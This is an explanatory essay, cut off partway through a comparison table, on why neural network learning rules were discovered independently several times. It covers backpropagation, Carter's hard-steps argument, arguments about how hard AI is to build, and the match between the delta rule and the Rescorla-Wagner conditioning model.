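# Repeated independent discovery of neural network learning rules

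## Learning rules and hard steps

An artificial neural network is a set of simple computing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. A learning rule is a formula for adjusting those strengths so that the network gets better at a task. Given an example and the network's response to it, the formula gives the amount by which to strengthen or weaken each connection. Engineers, mathematicians and psychologists worked out the main learning rules mostly between 1960 and 1986. Several were discovered more than once, often in fields whose members did not read each other's work. This is usually called multiple discovery, meaning that two or more people reach the same result without learning it from each other.

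Some people take the repeated discovery of learning rules as a sign that they are easy to find, and draw conclusions about how brains evolved or how hard artificial intelligence is to build. Judging that inference requires a little network engineering and some ideas from an argument about life on other planets, which the physicist Brandon Carter published in 1983. The two subjects are rarely discussed together.

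### Weights, errors and hidden units

A small network might have two input units, each set to 0 or 1, and one output unit. The connection from each input to the output has a weight, a number that multiplies the input. The output unit adds the results. With weights of 0.5 and 0.2 and both inputs at 1, the output is 0.7. If the correct output is 1, the error, which is the gap between the correct output and the actual one, is 0.3.

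Raising either weight a little would shrink the gap. If the second input had been 0, its weight would have contributed nothing, and changing it would not have helped with this example. Gradient descent applies this reasoning systematically. It calculates how fast the error would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly (the list of these rates is the gradient), changes all the weights a little in the direction that most reduces the error, and repeats. The delta rule of 1960 is little more than this calculation, which is very short for a network this shallow.

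An output unit that only adds its weighted inputs to a constant cannot output 1 when its two inputs match and 0 when they differ. The constant must be 1 for the output to be right when both inputs are 0. Switching on either input alone must bring the output down to 0, so each weight must be −1. But then switching on both inputs gives −1, when the right answer is 1.

Adding hidden units between input and output solves this problem. One hidden unit turns on only when the first input is on and the second is off, another does the reverse, and either one lowers the output. When the inputs match, both hidden units stay off and the output stays at 1. In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) trained a network on a larger version of the problem, detecting whether a row of six inputs was symmetrical about its middle. Starting from small random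 weights, training produced much the same solution after 1,425 passes through the 64 possible patterns, with two hidden units and weights of equal size and opposite sign.

Hidden units are hard to train because the task specifies what the output should be but not what the units in between should do. When the output is too high, the fault may lie in a connection from a hidden unit to the output, in an earlier connection, or in several at once. The right correction for an early weight also depends on the later ones. Strengthening a hidden unit's input lowers the output if the unit's connection to the output is negative, but raises it if that connection is positive. Working out how much each weight contributed to an error is called the credit assignment problem. A chess player who has lost a long game faces a similar problem in working out which of forty moves led to the loss, knowing only the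 final result.

Credit assignment with hidden units was always possible in principle. One can change a single weight slightly, run the network again, note whether the error fell, restore the weight and repeat this for every other weight. This is practical for the network above, which has six weights between its units, but a network with a million weights would need a million extra runs for a single small improvement. Backpropagation gets the same information from one forward pass and one backward pass. People lacked an efficient method, and they also lacked a reason to expect that it would work well, since gradient descent can stall at a point where every small change makes things worse although much better weights exist elsewhere. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams conceded that they had no guarantee against this. The formula could not show how often it would happen, but they reported that in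 their experiments networks very rarely got stuck anywhere bad, and that adding a few connections usually provided a way around.

### Carter's argument

In the literature on evolution, a hard step is an innovation whose expected waiting time exceeds the time available on a planet. Whether a step is hard therefore depends on how much time there is. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter 2007) illustrates this with a die. Rolling two sixes in a row is easy for someone with hundreds of throws and hard for someone with only a dozen, because the pair takes 42 throws on average and appears within a dozen throws about one time in four. A hard step would eventually happen on a planet that stayed habitable long enough, but most planets do not stay habitable that long.

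Carter's argument that human ancestry contains such steps starts from the timing of human evolution. The Earth is nearly 5 billion years old, and the Sun will burn hydrogen for about 10 billion years in all, so humans took roughly half of the time that the Sun seemed to allow. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) explains his reasoning. Nobody can calculate how long intelligent observers take to evolve on average. If the average is far shorter than the life of a star, observers should find themselves on a young planet, but humans do not. If it is about equal, that is a coincidence, since nothing connects the two. If it is far longer, most planets never produce observers, and the few that do must produce them before their star burns out and will tend to do so rather late. Carter settled on this last possibility.

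The number of hard steps can be estimated from how far through the Earth's habitable period humans appeared. The chance of completing n hard steps by time t grows as tⁿ, because each step's chance is roughly proportional to the time it has and all n must succeed. Planets that complete all the steps do so, on average, n/(n+1) of the way through their habitable period, which is halfway for one hard step, two thirds for two and five sixths for five. In 1983 humans seemed to be about halfway through, so Carter proposed one or two hard steps. Later climate research suggested that the warming Sun will make the Earth unfit for complex life in about 1 billion years. That puts humans about five sixths of the way through, and Carter raised his estimate to five or six, though anything from four to eight fits reasonably well.

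The argument is weakest where it dismisses the short average. Carter could think of no reason why observers who evolve easily should have arrived so late. Mills and colleagues suggest that the Earth's surface could not support animals for most of its history, and that each innovation may have come readily once conditions allowed it. Large animals need oxygen, for instance, and the air held too little of it until about the last billion years. Carter had considered oxygen in 2007 and replied that living things produced it, so the delay might itself reflect a hard step. Mills and colleagues claim only to offer a testable rival to the older model, not to have refuted it. They also list the most popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. The list does not include nervous systems or any mechanism of learning.

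### Five locks in one hour

If some steps were hard, it would be mostly impossible to tell which ones, or how hard they were, from the time each step took. An example in *The Great Filter*, by the economist Hanson (1998), shows why.

Someone has one hour to open five locks in order, by pure trial and error. The locks have one, two, three, four and five dials, with ten numbers on each dial, so each lock takes on average ten times as long as the one before. Only about one in ten thousand attempts opens all five locks within the hour. Hanson worked out the average times for these successful attempts alone.

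| Lock | Expected time with no deadline (hours) | Average time among successes (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| One dial | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| Two dials | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| Three dials | 1 | 0.20 |
| Four dials | 10 | 0.24 |
| Five dials | 100 | 0.24 |
| Time left over | | 0.24 |

The two easy locks take about their normal time. The other three take 12 to 14 minutes each, though one of them is a hundred times harder than another. Someone who saw only the times from successful runs could not tell the ten-hour lock from the hundred-hour lock. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) points out that even a lock with an expected time of a million years would open in about a quarter of an hour in the successful runs.

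This happens because a lock far too hard for the hour has nearly the same tiny chance of opening in any one minute as in any other. Making it harder lowers all those chances by about the same proportion, so fewer attempts succeed, but in those that do, the lock is no more likely to open late than before. The hard locks and the time left at the end therefore take similar shares of the time the easy locks don't use. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) calculate each share by subtracting the time the easy steps use from the available time, then dividing by the number of hard steps plus one. Here that is about 55 minutes divided by four, or a little under 14 minutes.

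The Earth's fossil record dates the major innovations in only one successful history. The gaps of several hundred million years between them may suggest how many hard steps there were, but they give almost no evidence of whether a given step would normally take ten billion years or ten trillion.

Hanson and colleagues note that the model they apply to planets appeared in 1953 as an account of cancer, which typically needs six or seven mutations in one cell, each very unlikely within a lifetime. A human body has some 30 trillion cells, so one cell often acquires all the mutations needed, and researchers have confirmed the predicted rise in risk with age. Cancer researchers can also count the people who stay healthy, but nobody has a count of the planets where evolution stalled. The blog post *New Hard Steps Results* reports that the statistician David Aldous has extended the result on timing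 to branching paths, in which several processes compete at each fork, but that he also warned against relying too much on simple models.

### What every observer finds

An observation selection effect is a bias that arises because observers can gather evidence only where they exist. In the lock example, the bias arises because we hear only about the successes. In the evolution of intelligence, it arises because any species able to ask how likely intelligence is to evolve will find that its own ancestors evolved nervous systems, however unlikely that was.

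Shulman and Bostrom contrast two extreme cases. In one, simple algorithms for intelligence are plentiful, a smooth path of improvements leads from the first nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life end up with something like people. In the other, workable algorithms are so rare that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produces anything like people. In both cases, every civilization that evolves will find that evolution succeeded in its own past, so this success does not obviously favor either case.

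"Obviously" is needed there because philosophers disagree about how to reason from one's own existence. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, observers should reason as if they were a random draw from all the observers in some class. Every member of the class "evolved civilizations" sees a successful history, so seeing one is no evidence for the easy case. Carter reasoned this way. Under the rival Self-Indication Assumption, one's own existence is evidence for hypotheses on which there are many observers. This favors the easy case by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ before any fossil evidence is considered. Shulman and Bostrom allow that drawing a strong empirical conclusion from so little evidence may seem objectionable, and that objection seems reasonable.

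Even on the first view, the effect guarantees only that each innovation necessary for observers happened once, in the observers' own line of descent. Repeated evolution in separate lineages is therefore evidence that an innovation is easy. Image-forming eyes evolved perhaps 40 times, and Mills and colleagues cite the biologist Ernst Mayr's conclusion that evolving them is "not at all improbable." Shulman and Bostrom have no similar evidence for nervous systems. Octopuses and crows became clever independently, but on their account both started from a primitive nervous system that had evolved only once, in a common ancestor. If evolving that nervous system involved a hard step, such as finding a way for connections between neurons to change usefully with experience, the octopus's intelligence would not help detect it.

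### Hard for evolution and hard for engineers

Human inventors also searched for learning rules, and they succeeded several times. Their success is direct evidence about design difficulty, which is how much searching engineers need to do to find a workable version of something, given their knowledge and machines. It is not direct evidence about evolutionary hardness, although the inventors look like the missing second trial.

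A learning rule could be easier or harder for people to find than for evolution. Several differences would make it easier for people. Engineers run computers on mains electricity, as Shulman and Bostrom remark, so they don't need to reinvent the chemistry by which cells get their energy. An engineer who thinks of asking for the gradient can derive it on paper, whereas natural selection can only try variants and keep those that reproduce. Research also fits poorly with the assumption in Hanson's model that a failed attempt doesn't change the chance of later success, though that assumption is fair for blind trial and error. On the other hand, Shulman and Bostrom raise the possibility that early neurons were extraordinarily difficult to design, since computer models of single neurons predict well but may still miss something subtle that matters. People and evolution may also have been searching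 for different rules. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams wrote that their procedure, as it stood, was not a plausible model of learning in brains.

Evolution's search for learning rules and engineers' search can each be evidence about the other because both run, at least in part, over the same space of possible mechanisms. If workable learning rules are common in that space, and rough versions of them still work, then evolution's blind search and engineers' informed one should both find a rule fairly soon, whereas both should struggle if such rules are rare and fragile. The evolutionary argument for AI relies on this link to reason from evolution's success to the prospects of engineers. Given repeated discovery, one can also reason in the other direction, from engineers' success to how hard the search was for evolution.

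The reversed argument has the advantage that humans would exist, and could ask about the origin of nervous systems, even if nobody had ever thought of backpropagation. No selection effect like Carter's guaranteed that the inventors would succeed, and the record includes their failures and delays as well as their successes. The time they took is therefore evidence of how hard the search was, unlike the opening times in Hanson's table. But it is evidence only for searchers who already had mathematics, a brain that could learn and, in most cases, computers. If people found the main learning rules repeatedly and fast, the rules were easy for them, but they may not have been easy for natural selection, which started with none of those things.

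## Three views of what repeated discovery shows

There are at least three views of what it shows when several people independently find the same learning rule. Such rules may be easy to find once somebody has posed the problem. The finders may have shared so much knowledge and equipment that their successes were not separate trials. Or finding the rule may never have been the hard part of building something that learns. The published arguments behind these views concern intelligence or science in general, and applying them to learning rules extends them beyond what their proponents argued.

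### View one: learning rules are easy to find

The roboticist Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, argued that intelligence is easier to build than people sometimes assume, because it evolved more than once. Vertebrates and mollusks descend from an animal something like a hydra, with two layers of cells and a simple net of nerves. Octopuses and squid later evolved large brains and image-forming eyes separately from vertebrates. An octopus's brain, unlike a vertebrate's, forms a ring around its esophagus, and its optic nerve joins the back of the retina, so it has no blind spot. Moravec described a film in which an octopus finds a lobster in a corked fishbowl. For a long while it probes the bowl and retreats to its lair. Then it comes straight out, holds the bowl with three arms, and pulls on the cork with a fourth.

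Moravec drew from such cases the general rule that if something evolved, designing an equally good one is not impossibly difficult. He reasoned that the number of ways to assemble a device rises exponentially with the number of parts, so natural selection and engineers both have to work in stages, first getting small assemblies right and then combining them. Suppose a device has 30 on-off switches and only one setting works. Trying every setting takes about a billion trials, but if the switches fall into six groups of five that can be tested separately, 192 trials are enough. This method fails on a combination lock, which gives no sign that the first dials are right until all of them are. Nobody knows in advance whether the route to intelligence can be tested in stages, like the grouped switches, or is more like the lock.

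In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) argued from two premises, that evolution produced human-level intelligence and that if evolution could do it, people can probably do it within centuries. Evolution worked without foresight, so people, who have some, should be much faster. Chalmers acknowledged that evolution might have needed enormous luck, or a history too complex for anyone to reproduce. He still thought the argument made a reasonable initial case, though he conceded that every path to AI had so far proved surprisingly difficult.

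Shulman and Bostrom discuss Moravec and Chalmers as proponents of the evolutionary argument. They call one version of it the argument from problem difficulty:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, then producing it is not hard for evolutionary processes.
3. If producing it is not hard for evolution, then engineers will not find it extremely difficult to build machines that match human intelligence.
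4. If building such machines is not extremely difficult, somebody will probably manage it before too long.
5. Therefore, engineers will produce human-level machine intelligence before too long.

Shulman and Bostrom accept the first premise and are willing to grant the fourth. The observation selection effect casts doubt on the second, but convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve the same ability, partly removes that doubt. Humans and octopuses last shared an ancestor, a tiny wormlike creature, at least 560 million years ago. Humans and crows last shared one about 300 million years ago, and humans and elephants about 100 million years ago. All these lineages later evolved complex learning, memory and tool use. Shulman and Bostrom reason that our confidence that intelligence is hard to evolve is the sum of our confidence in each way it could be hard. Convergence rules out some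 of those ways, so the total should fall.

Convergent evolution rules out some ways that intelligence could be hard to evolve, but only between the first nervous systems and brains like those of crows. It doesn't help with the single origin of nervous systems, or with the stretch from crows to humans. Only one surviving species has completed that last stretch, but this is weak evidence that it is hard. Humans occupied the niche of dominant tool user and, according to Shulman and Bostrom, drove all other hominids to extinction, so an intelligent species may usually be alone even where intelligence evolves easily.

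Similar behavior can also come from different mechanisms. Chess programs beat people at chess, but their methods are hard to adapt to other tasks, and an octopus's brain may likewise be a design that does not scale up. The lineages that evolved clever brains were also not fully independent. Eyes evolved many times, yet all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, and they share some regulatory genes, such as PAX6, that the common ancestor already had. Several lineages may have been able to evolve clever brains because they inherited some equally obscure trait, and that trait may have taken extraordinary luck to evolve. Newer reporting quoted by the economist DeLong strengthens the evidence of convergence but does not remove this doubt. Birds and mammals evolved brain regions for complex cognition independently, and the regions develop at different times and in different orders, yet the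 mature circuits look remarkably alike.

Shulman and Bostrom point out that the third premise, about engineers' skill, needs support from outside the evolutionary argument. It also can't rest on simply rerunning evolution. They estimated that simulating a billion years of nervous systems in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, when the most powerful computer of the time could perform 10¹⁶. Shortcuts would reduce the requirement, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether by 5 orders of magnitude or by 25. Repeated discovery of learning rules is the right kind of outside support because it shows people finding, by thought and experiment, a mechanism that plausibly matters for intelligence, although they would need other mechanisms too.

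Repeated invention is also a rough parallel to convergent evolution. The technology writer Kelly (2010) suggests that if technology does converge as living things do, then replaying history would produce much the same inventions in much the same order. Kelly admits in *Progression of the Inevitable* that convincing proof would require actually running history more than once. For learning rules, the argument would go like this:

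1. People in several fields found the same learning rules without learning of them from each other.
2. If workable rules were rare, or if only one narrow line of thought led to them, so many separate successes would be very unlikely.
3. Therefore, workable learning rules are easy to find once someone has posed the problem.

The best support for the second premise is the variety of the discoverers' aims, more than their number. The engineers who published the delta rule in 1960 were designing machines, while the psychologists behind the Rescorla-Wagner model of 1972 were explaining how animals learn. When people with different aims arrive at matching formulas, many lines of thought probably lead there. But a list of successful discoveries leaves out everyone who tried and gave up. A rule that two people found was easy to find if only three looked for it, but not if a thousand did.

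### View two: the finders were not separate trials

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. The list credits the telephone to Bell and Gray, and natural selection to Darwin and Wallace. According to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any single inventor. As an example of missing preconditions, Ogburn noted that nobody could have invented the streetcar with the tools and materials of the last ice age.

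The sociologist Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" under two conditions. The necessary knowledge and tools must have accumulated, and enough investigators must have turned their attention to the problem, either because society needs an answer or because developments within the science have led them to it. Merton observed that people had been rediscovering this idea for centuries. His partial list of them includes Macaulay, Comte, Engels and Einstein.

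In an earlier paper, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, Merton proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples," so discoveries made only once are the ones that need special explanation. Many of Henry Cavendish's discoveries, for example, remained unknown after his death, and other people made them again. Merton still thought that genius mattered, because one great scientist can do what would otherwise take many lesser ones.

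Merton was arguing against the idea that science depends on indispensable individuals. His explanation of why scientists who never meet make the same discovery matters more for learning rules. They are, he wrote, "responding to much the same social and intellectual forces." If so, multiple discoverers are independent only in the sense that they did not copy each other. They may still owe their success to the same causes, and then their successes are not separate tests of how hard the discovery was. The argument can be set out as follows:

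1. A discovery becomes nearly inevitable when its prerequisites are in place and enough people are working on the problem.
2. The people who found the learning rules shared the main prerequisites: calculus, computers, a similar statement of the problem, and brains that already learn.
3. When searchers share whatever made success likely, their successes show that those advantages were sufficient. They do not show how hard the search would be without them.
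4. Therefore, repeated discovery of learning rules is little evidence about how hard such rules are to find from a different starting point, such as that of natural selection.

If thirty students who took the same course all solve the same exam problem, the course evidently prepared them well. But we can infer very little from their success about how long someone who had never taken the course would need to solve the problem, and a thirty-first correct answer would hardly help.

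Earlier work gave the people who discovered learning rules substantial help. Calculus supplies both the idea of a gradient and a way to compute it. Computers matter because learning takes many small changes. Even the small symmetry experiment by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams required processing 91,200 examples, which would be impractical by hand. The statement of the problem, which natural selection did not have, may have helped most. Once someone has described a machine as a set of adjustable numbers and its performance as an error to reduce, it is natural to ask how the error changes with each number.

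One reasonable reply is that some of the prerequisites were also discovered independently more than once. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* lists calculus, which Newton and Leibniz each developed, among the standard examples. Perhaps every step was easy given the one before. But Newton and Leibniz inherited much of the same mathematics, and even the first step was taken by people who could already learn. These repeated discoveries make human discovery look easier, but none of them started where evolution did.

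The second premise also applies more to some discoverers than to others. Two engineers with similar training who read the same journals have much more in common than an engineer and a psychologist. Some repetitions therefore still count as evidence under this argument. A match between distant fields is stronger evidence than several matches within one field, provided that the fields were in fact distant and the match is real.

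Lists of multiple discoveries often count loosely similar work as the same discovery. Ogburn and Thomas credit the principle of hydrostatics to both Archimedes and Simon Stevin, who lived about eighteen centuries apart. They list both the Wright brothers and Samuel Langley as inventors of the flying machine, though Langley's steam-powered craft of the 1890s were unpiloted models. They name five discoverers of the law of conservation of energy. The historian Thomas Kuhn argued in *Energy Conservation as an Example of Simultaneous Discovery* (1959) that the people credited with that law had not all said the same thing, and that their work looks like a single discovery mainly in hindsight. More recently, a researcher who studies pairs of papers reporting the same discovery wrote in INSEAD Knowledge that some pairs match more closely than others.

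The broader the description of a learning rule, the easier it is to find a second discoverer. "A method for learning from errors" would have far more inventors than any particular formula. Some entries in a list of repeated discoveries may therefore not be true repetitions, which can weaken the case that learning rules are easy to discover. But if several people looked for a rule and found different ones that all worked, workable rules are more plentiful than if everyone had found the same one. The case is weaker when the match exists only in the description, or when a rule resembles the others but did not work.

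Even a perfect list of multiple discoveries would not show how often they occur. According to a discussion quoted on the blog (Roughly) Daily, Merton's 261 examples from 1961 and the earlier list suggest that multiple invention isn't particularly rare, but they do not give its rate.

### View three: the rule was never the hard part

Both sides of the dispute about separate trials treat the discovery of the rule as the event whose difficulty matters. It may not be. A learning rule is a short formula, and much else has to be in place before anything useful learns by it:

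1. A system that learns well needs a learning rule, but it also needs parts that can carry the rule out, an architecture (an arrangement of units and connections) that suits the task, enough data and enough computing power.
2. Repeated discovery is evidence only about how hard the rule was to find.
3. At least one of the other requirements was much harder to meet than finding the rule.
4. Therefore, repeated discovery of the rule shows little about how hard it is to produce a capable learning system, whether by engineering or by evolution.

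Most of the dispute is over the third premise, and its supporters disagree about which requirement was hardest to meet. Moravec thought it was computing power, although he also used the evolutionary argument. He worked on computer vision and estimated how far his machine fell short of a human. The optic nerve has about a million fibers, so he treated an image as a million points. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that applies one simple operation, such as picking out fine detail, so he counted a thousand operations per image. The eye handles about ten images a second, which makes 10,000 operations a second, each on a whole image. The PDP-10, then the standard computer in AI research, needed at least 160 seconds for one of these operations, so it was at least 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec then reduced the figure to about 100,000, because a computer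 would not need to apply every operation to every part of every image.

Moravec used the history of flight to make both of his points. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but Langley's steam-powered aircraft showed how difficult it was without enough power for the weight. "With enough power anything will fly," he wrote, and people can refine a wing after some experience with bad airplanes. On this analogy, a learning rule discovered in the 1960s or 1970s was a wing without an engine, which several people could design but nobody could fly. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec argued that AI performance tends to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster machines.

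His adviser, the computer scientist John McCarthy, held nearly the opposite view. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls McCarthy writing that existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI but the theory was missing, and joking that it would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. McCarthy's files also contain *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), which express doubt that the ideas of the day would be enough even with a billion times the processing power. A good way of training hidden units could have been one of the ideas missing in 1976, so McCarthy's position does not by itself imply that the learning rule was the easy part.

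Chalmers's opinion is better evidence that a learning rule was not enough, because it came later. He wrote in 2010 that the main bottleneck was software and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams had published their account of backpropagation 24 years earlier, so he can hardly have meant that nobody knew how to calculate a gradient. Moravec thought the machines were too slow and Chalmers thought important algorithms were missing, but they could both have agreed that a learning rule was not enough.

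In biology, the hard part may have been building the rule out of cells. To apply the delta rule, a connection must change in proportion to both its input and the error at the output. On a computer, this takes one line of code, and the machine stores the new weight precisely enough. In an animal, cells have to detect the error, carry that information to the right connections, combine it there with a trace of recent activity, and make a lasting change. Backpropagation requires more, because the correction for an early connection also depends on the strengths of later ones. The formula does not specify how cells could do any of this, and engineers who rediscovered it did not have to work that out.

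Shulman and Bostrom caution that early neurons may have been extraordinarily difficult to design, and convergence among animals that inherited their neurons cannot rule this out. They raise it only as a possibility, somewhat less implausible than the idea that something about the Earth's geology would trouble AI designers. It leaves a gap in the evidence that intelligence is easy to produce, and nobody has shown that anything fills it.

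Shulman and Bostrom mention in a note another way architecture could have been difficult for evolution. Suppose nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but only a few of the possible designs can scale up to anything like a human brain. Animals with the first design to evolve then occupy the niches in which a better one might have evolved, and most planets are stuck with a poor design. Human observers would be descended from animals with one of the good designs, and the dates in their fossil record would look normal. Evolution might then find some learning rule easily but very rarely find one in a nervous system that can scale up. Shulman and Bostrom add that engineers could run into similar dead ends, but that people can more easily abandon an approach and try another.

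The view that the rule was never the hard part can be too easy to defend, because its defenders can always attribute a system's failure to something else that was missing. They need evidence that the same rule, with little or no change, began to work well once people supplied more computing power, more data or a better architecture. If people had to keep changing the rule before it was useful, then the early discoverers had not found everything that mattered, and some of the difficulty was in the rule.

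### What would decide between them

The views are compatible in part. One could think that learning rules were easy for anyone who had calculus, that this says little about evolution, and that computers were the main obstacle to using them. How much weight each view deserves depends on several matters of fact:

1. What people found. The delta rule and the Rescorla-Wagner model may be the same rule in two vocabularies, or they may match only under certain conditions. The different versions of backpropagation raise the same issue. If the matches are close, there really were repetitions to explain.
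2. How independent the finders were. Finders who had different training, different aims and no common source strengthen the case that the rules are easy to find. A common textbook, teacher or earlier paper weakens it.
3. How long the search took, and what was missing afterwards. A short interval between a clear statement of the problem and its solution would suggest that the rule was easy. A long interval between the solution and capable machines would suggest that the hard part was somewhere else.
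4. Whether automated search finds the same rules. A program that tries out formulas has not studied calculus, so its success would partly answer the objection that all the finders had the same education. The answer would be weaker if the program's designers had built the important ideas into the search.
5. What the counts and dates imply about difficulty. The same number of discoveries can mean different things depending on how many people were searching, how much they shared, and whether one is asking about engineers or about natural selection.

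## The delta rule and the Rescorla-Wagner model of conditioning

In 1960 two electrical engineers at Stanford published a rule for training a machine to sort patterns. In 1972 two psychologists at Yale published an equation for how strongly an animal comes to associate a light or tone with an electric shock. The two formulas are identical under a few conditions, which makes this one of the best cases for the view that learning rules are easy to find. The strength of this case depends on how exact the match is, whether the psychologists knew of the engineers' work, and whether animals learn as the equation describes.

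### The engineers' machine

The delta rule can be derived from squared error in three lines. A unit has inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and output y, and the correct output is d.

1. The output is y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, and half the squared error is E = ½(d − y)².
2. As weight wᵢ increases, E changes at the rate −(d − y)xᵢ.
3. Gradient descent moves each weight the opposite way, so Δwᵢ = c(d − y)xᵢ.

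Here c is the learning rate, a small positive number, and the ½ only cancels a 2 in the second line. In the earlier example, with weights of 0.5 and 0.2 and an error of 0.3, a learning rate of 0.1 adds 0.03 to each weight and raises the output from 0.7 to 0.76.

Widrow and Hoff (1960), in *Adaptive Switching Circuits*, applied the rule in a machine about the size of a lunch pail, which they called Adaline, for "adaptive linear." An operator entered a pattern on a four-by-four grid of toggle switches, each of which sent +1 or −1, and set another switch to the correct answer. The machine had 17 adjustable weights, one for each switch in the grid and one for an input fixed at +1. In a routine that Widrow and Hoff called "purely mechanical," the operator read the error on a meter and adjusted each weight by hand to remove one seventeenth of it, which left no error for that pattern. The next pattern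 usually produced a new error, and the operator kept going until the errors stayed small.

Adaline was meant to give a yes-or-no answer, depending on whether the weighted sum was above or below zero. But Widrow and Hoff measured the error on the sum itself. This was essential because a threshold unit's output usually doesn't change when a weight changes slightly, so it doesn't show which way to adjust the weight.

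The machine learned quickly, usually adapting after 10 to 20 patterns. In one test, Widrow and Hoff made 100 noisy versions of the letters X, T, C and J on a three-by-three grid, with errors in a tenth of the squares. With the best weights they could find after many passes through all 100, the machine still misclassified 12. They then started again from zero four times, each time training the machine on only ten patterns chosen at random. It misclassified 25, 19, 20 and 28 of the 100, close to what Widrow's statistical theory predicted.

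That theory came from Widrow's earlier work on devices that predict the next value of a signal. One could improve such a predictor by testing a small change to each setting in turn. Widrow and Hoff saw that these trials are unnecessary for a unit that adds its inputs. The slope for each weight is a constant times the error times the input, so the machine could find it "without squaring and averaging and without actual differentiation."

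The mathematics behind the delta rule predates Adaline. In 1937 the Polish mathematician Stefan Kaczmarz published a method for solving a set of linear equations that makes the smallest change to the current guess needed to satisfy one equation, then moves on to the next. Each of Adaline's training patterns gives one such equation, in which the weighted sum of the inputs must equal the correct output. Because all 17 inputs are +1 or −1, the smallest change that removes the error alters every weight by a seventeenth of it. Adaline's operator made these changes by hand, and so was carrying out Kaczmarz's method. In 1951 the statisticians Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro showed how to converge on a target from noisy measurements by taking smaller and smaller steps. The delta rule with a shrinking learning rate is a procedure of this type, and it settles on the weights with the least squared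 error even when no weights fit every example.

Kaczmarz was solving equations and had no learning machine in mind. If his method counts as the delta rule, the rule had been found at least once before 1960. Otherwise, Widrow and Hoff's main contribution was the idea that a machine could use such a method to learn from examples.

### The psychologists' equation

In Pavlovian conditioning, an experimenter repeatedly presents a cue, such as a light, followed by something that matters to the animal, such as food or a shock, and the animal learns to respond to the cue. In the 1950s, Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller described this general kind of learning with equations in which each trial closes a fixed fraction of the gap between the current level of responding and the maximum. If the fraction is a fifth and the maximum is 1, the level rises from 0 to 0.2, then 0.36, then 0.49.

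For a single cue, this equation is already the delta rule, as Dayan and Long note about its modern version in *Statistical Models of Conditioning*. Psychologists therefore had the one-input case before Adaline existed. They did not yet have a good account of what happens when several cues appear together. The obvious extension was to update each cue's associative strength separately, based on the gap between that strength and its target.

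Experiments in the late 1960s showed that this was wrong. Leon Kamin, at McMaster University in Ontario, first taught rats that a light signaled a shock. He then presented the light together with a tone, followed by the same shock. The rats learned almost nothing about the tone, although the shock followed it every time. Rats without the earlier training did learn about it. Kamin called this blocking. According to *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model* (Siegel and Allan, 1996), psychologists had usually explained such results by saying the animal was not attending to the second cue. Kamin proposed that animals learn about an event only to the extent that it surprises them, and these rats already expected the shock because of the light.

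Robert Rescorla had meanwhile argued that the correlation between a cue and an outcome matters more than how often they occur together, and Allan Wagner's group at Yale had found other cases in which pairing produced little learning. Rescorla moved to Yale, and the two of them built a model that covered all these results. They presented it in May 1969 at a conference at McMaster, with Kamin among the participants, and published it in 1972. The equation is:

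ΔVᵢ = αᵢβ(λ − ΣV)

Vᵢ is the associative strength of cue i, meaning how strongly the animal connects it with the outcome, and ΣV is the total strength of all cues present on the trial. λ is the maximum strength the outcome can support, and it is zero on trials when the outcome doesn't occur. αᵢ is the salience of the cue, which is higher for a bright light than for a dim one, and β is a learning rate that may differ between trials with and without the outcome. The strengths of absent cues do not change.

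The important difference from the older equation is ΣV, which makes the change in each cue's associative strength depend on the gap between the outcome and the combined prediction from all the cues.

### Two examples with numbers

Suppose λ is 1 and αβ is 0.2 for every cue. After 20 trials with the light alone, the light's strength is 0.99. The experimenter then adds the tone, which starts at zero. The total is still 0.99, almost equal to λ, so the tone gains only about 0.002 on the first joint trial and never gets above 0.006. Without the earlier training on the light, the two cues would have divided the total equally and each ended at 0.5. If each cue's change had depended only on its own strength, the tone would have reached 0.89 after ten joint trials.

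In the other, less intuitive example, the experimenter trains the light and the tone separately until each has a strength of 1, and then presents them together, followed by the usual shock. Together they predict twice as much shock as arrives.

| Joint trial | Total prediction | Gap | Strength of each cue afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | −1.00 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.60 | −0.60 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 1.36 | −0.36 | 0.61 |
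| 10 | 1.01 | −0.01 | 0.50 |

When two cues that each fully predict a shock appear together before the same shock, both lose half their strength in the model, although the shock has followed them on every trial. Psychologists call this overexpectation, and Rescorla reported a loss of this kind in 1970. If pairing always strengthened associations, there would be no loss. The result is unremarkable to an engineer, because a unit with two weights of 1 outputs 2 when the correct output is 1, and the delta rule reduces both weights to correct the error of −1.

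### Where the formulas match

Barto and Sutton (1981), in *Goal Seeking Components for Adaptive Intelligence*, set out the correspondence term by term.

| Delta rule | Rescorla-Wagner model |
|---|---|
| Input xᵢ | 1 if the cue is present, 0 if it is absent |
| Weight wᵢ | Associative strength Vᵢ |
| Output y | Total strength of the cues present |
| Correct output d | λ if the outcome occurs, 0 if it does not |
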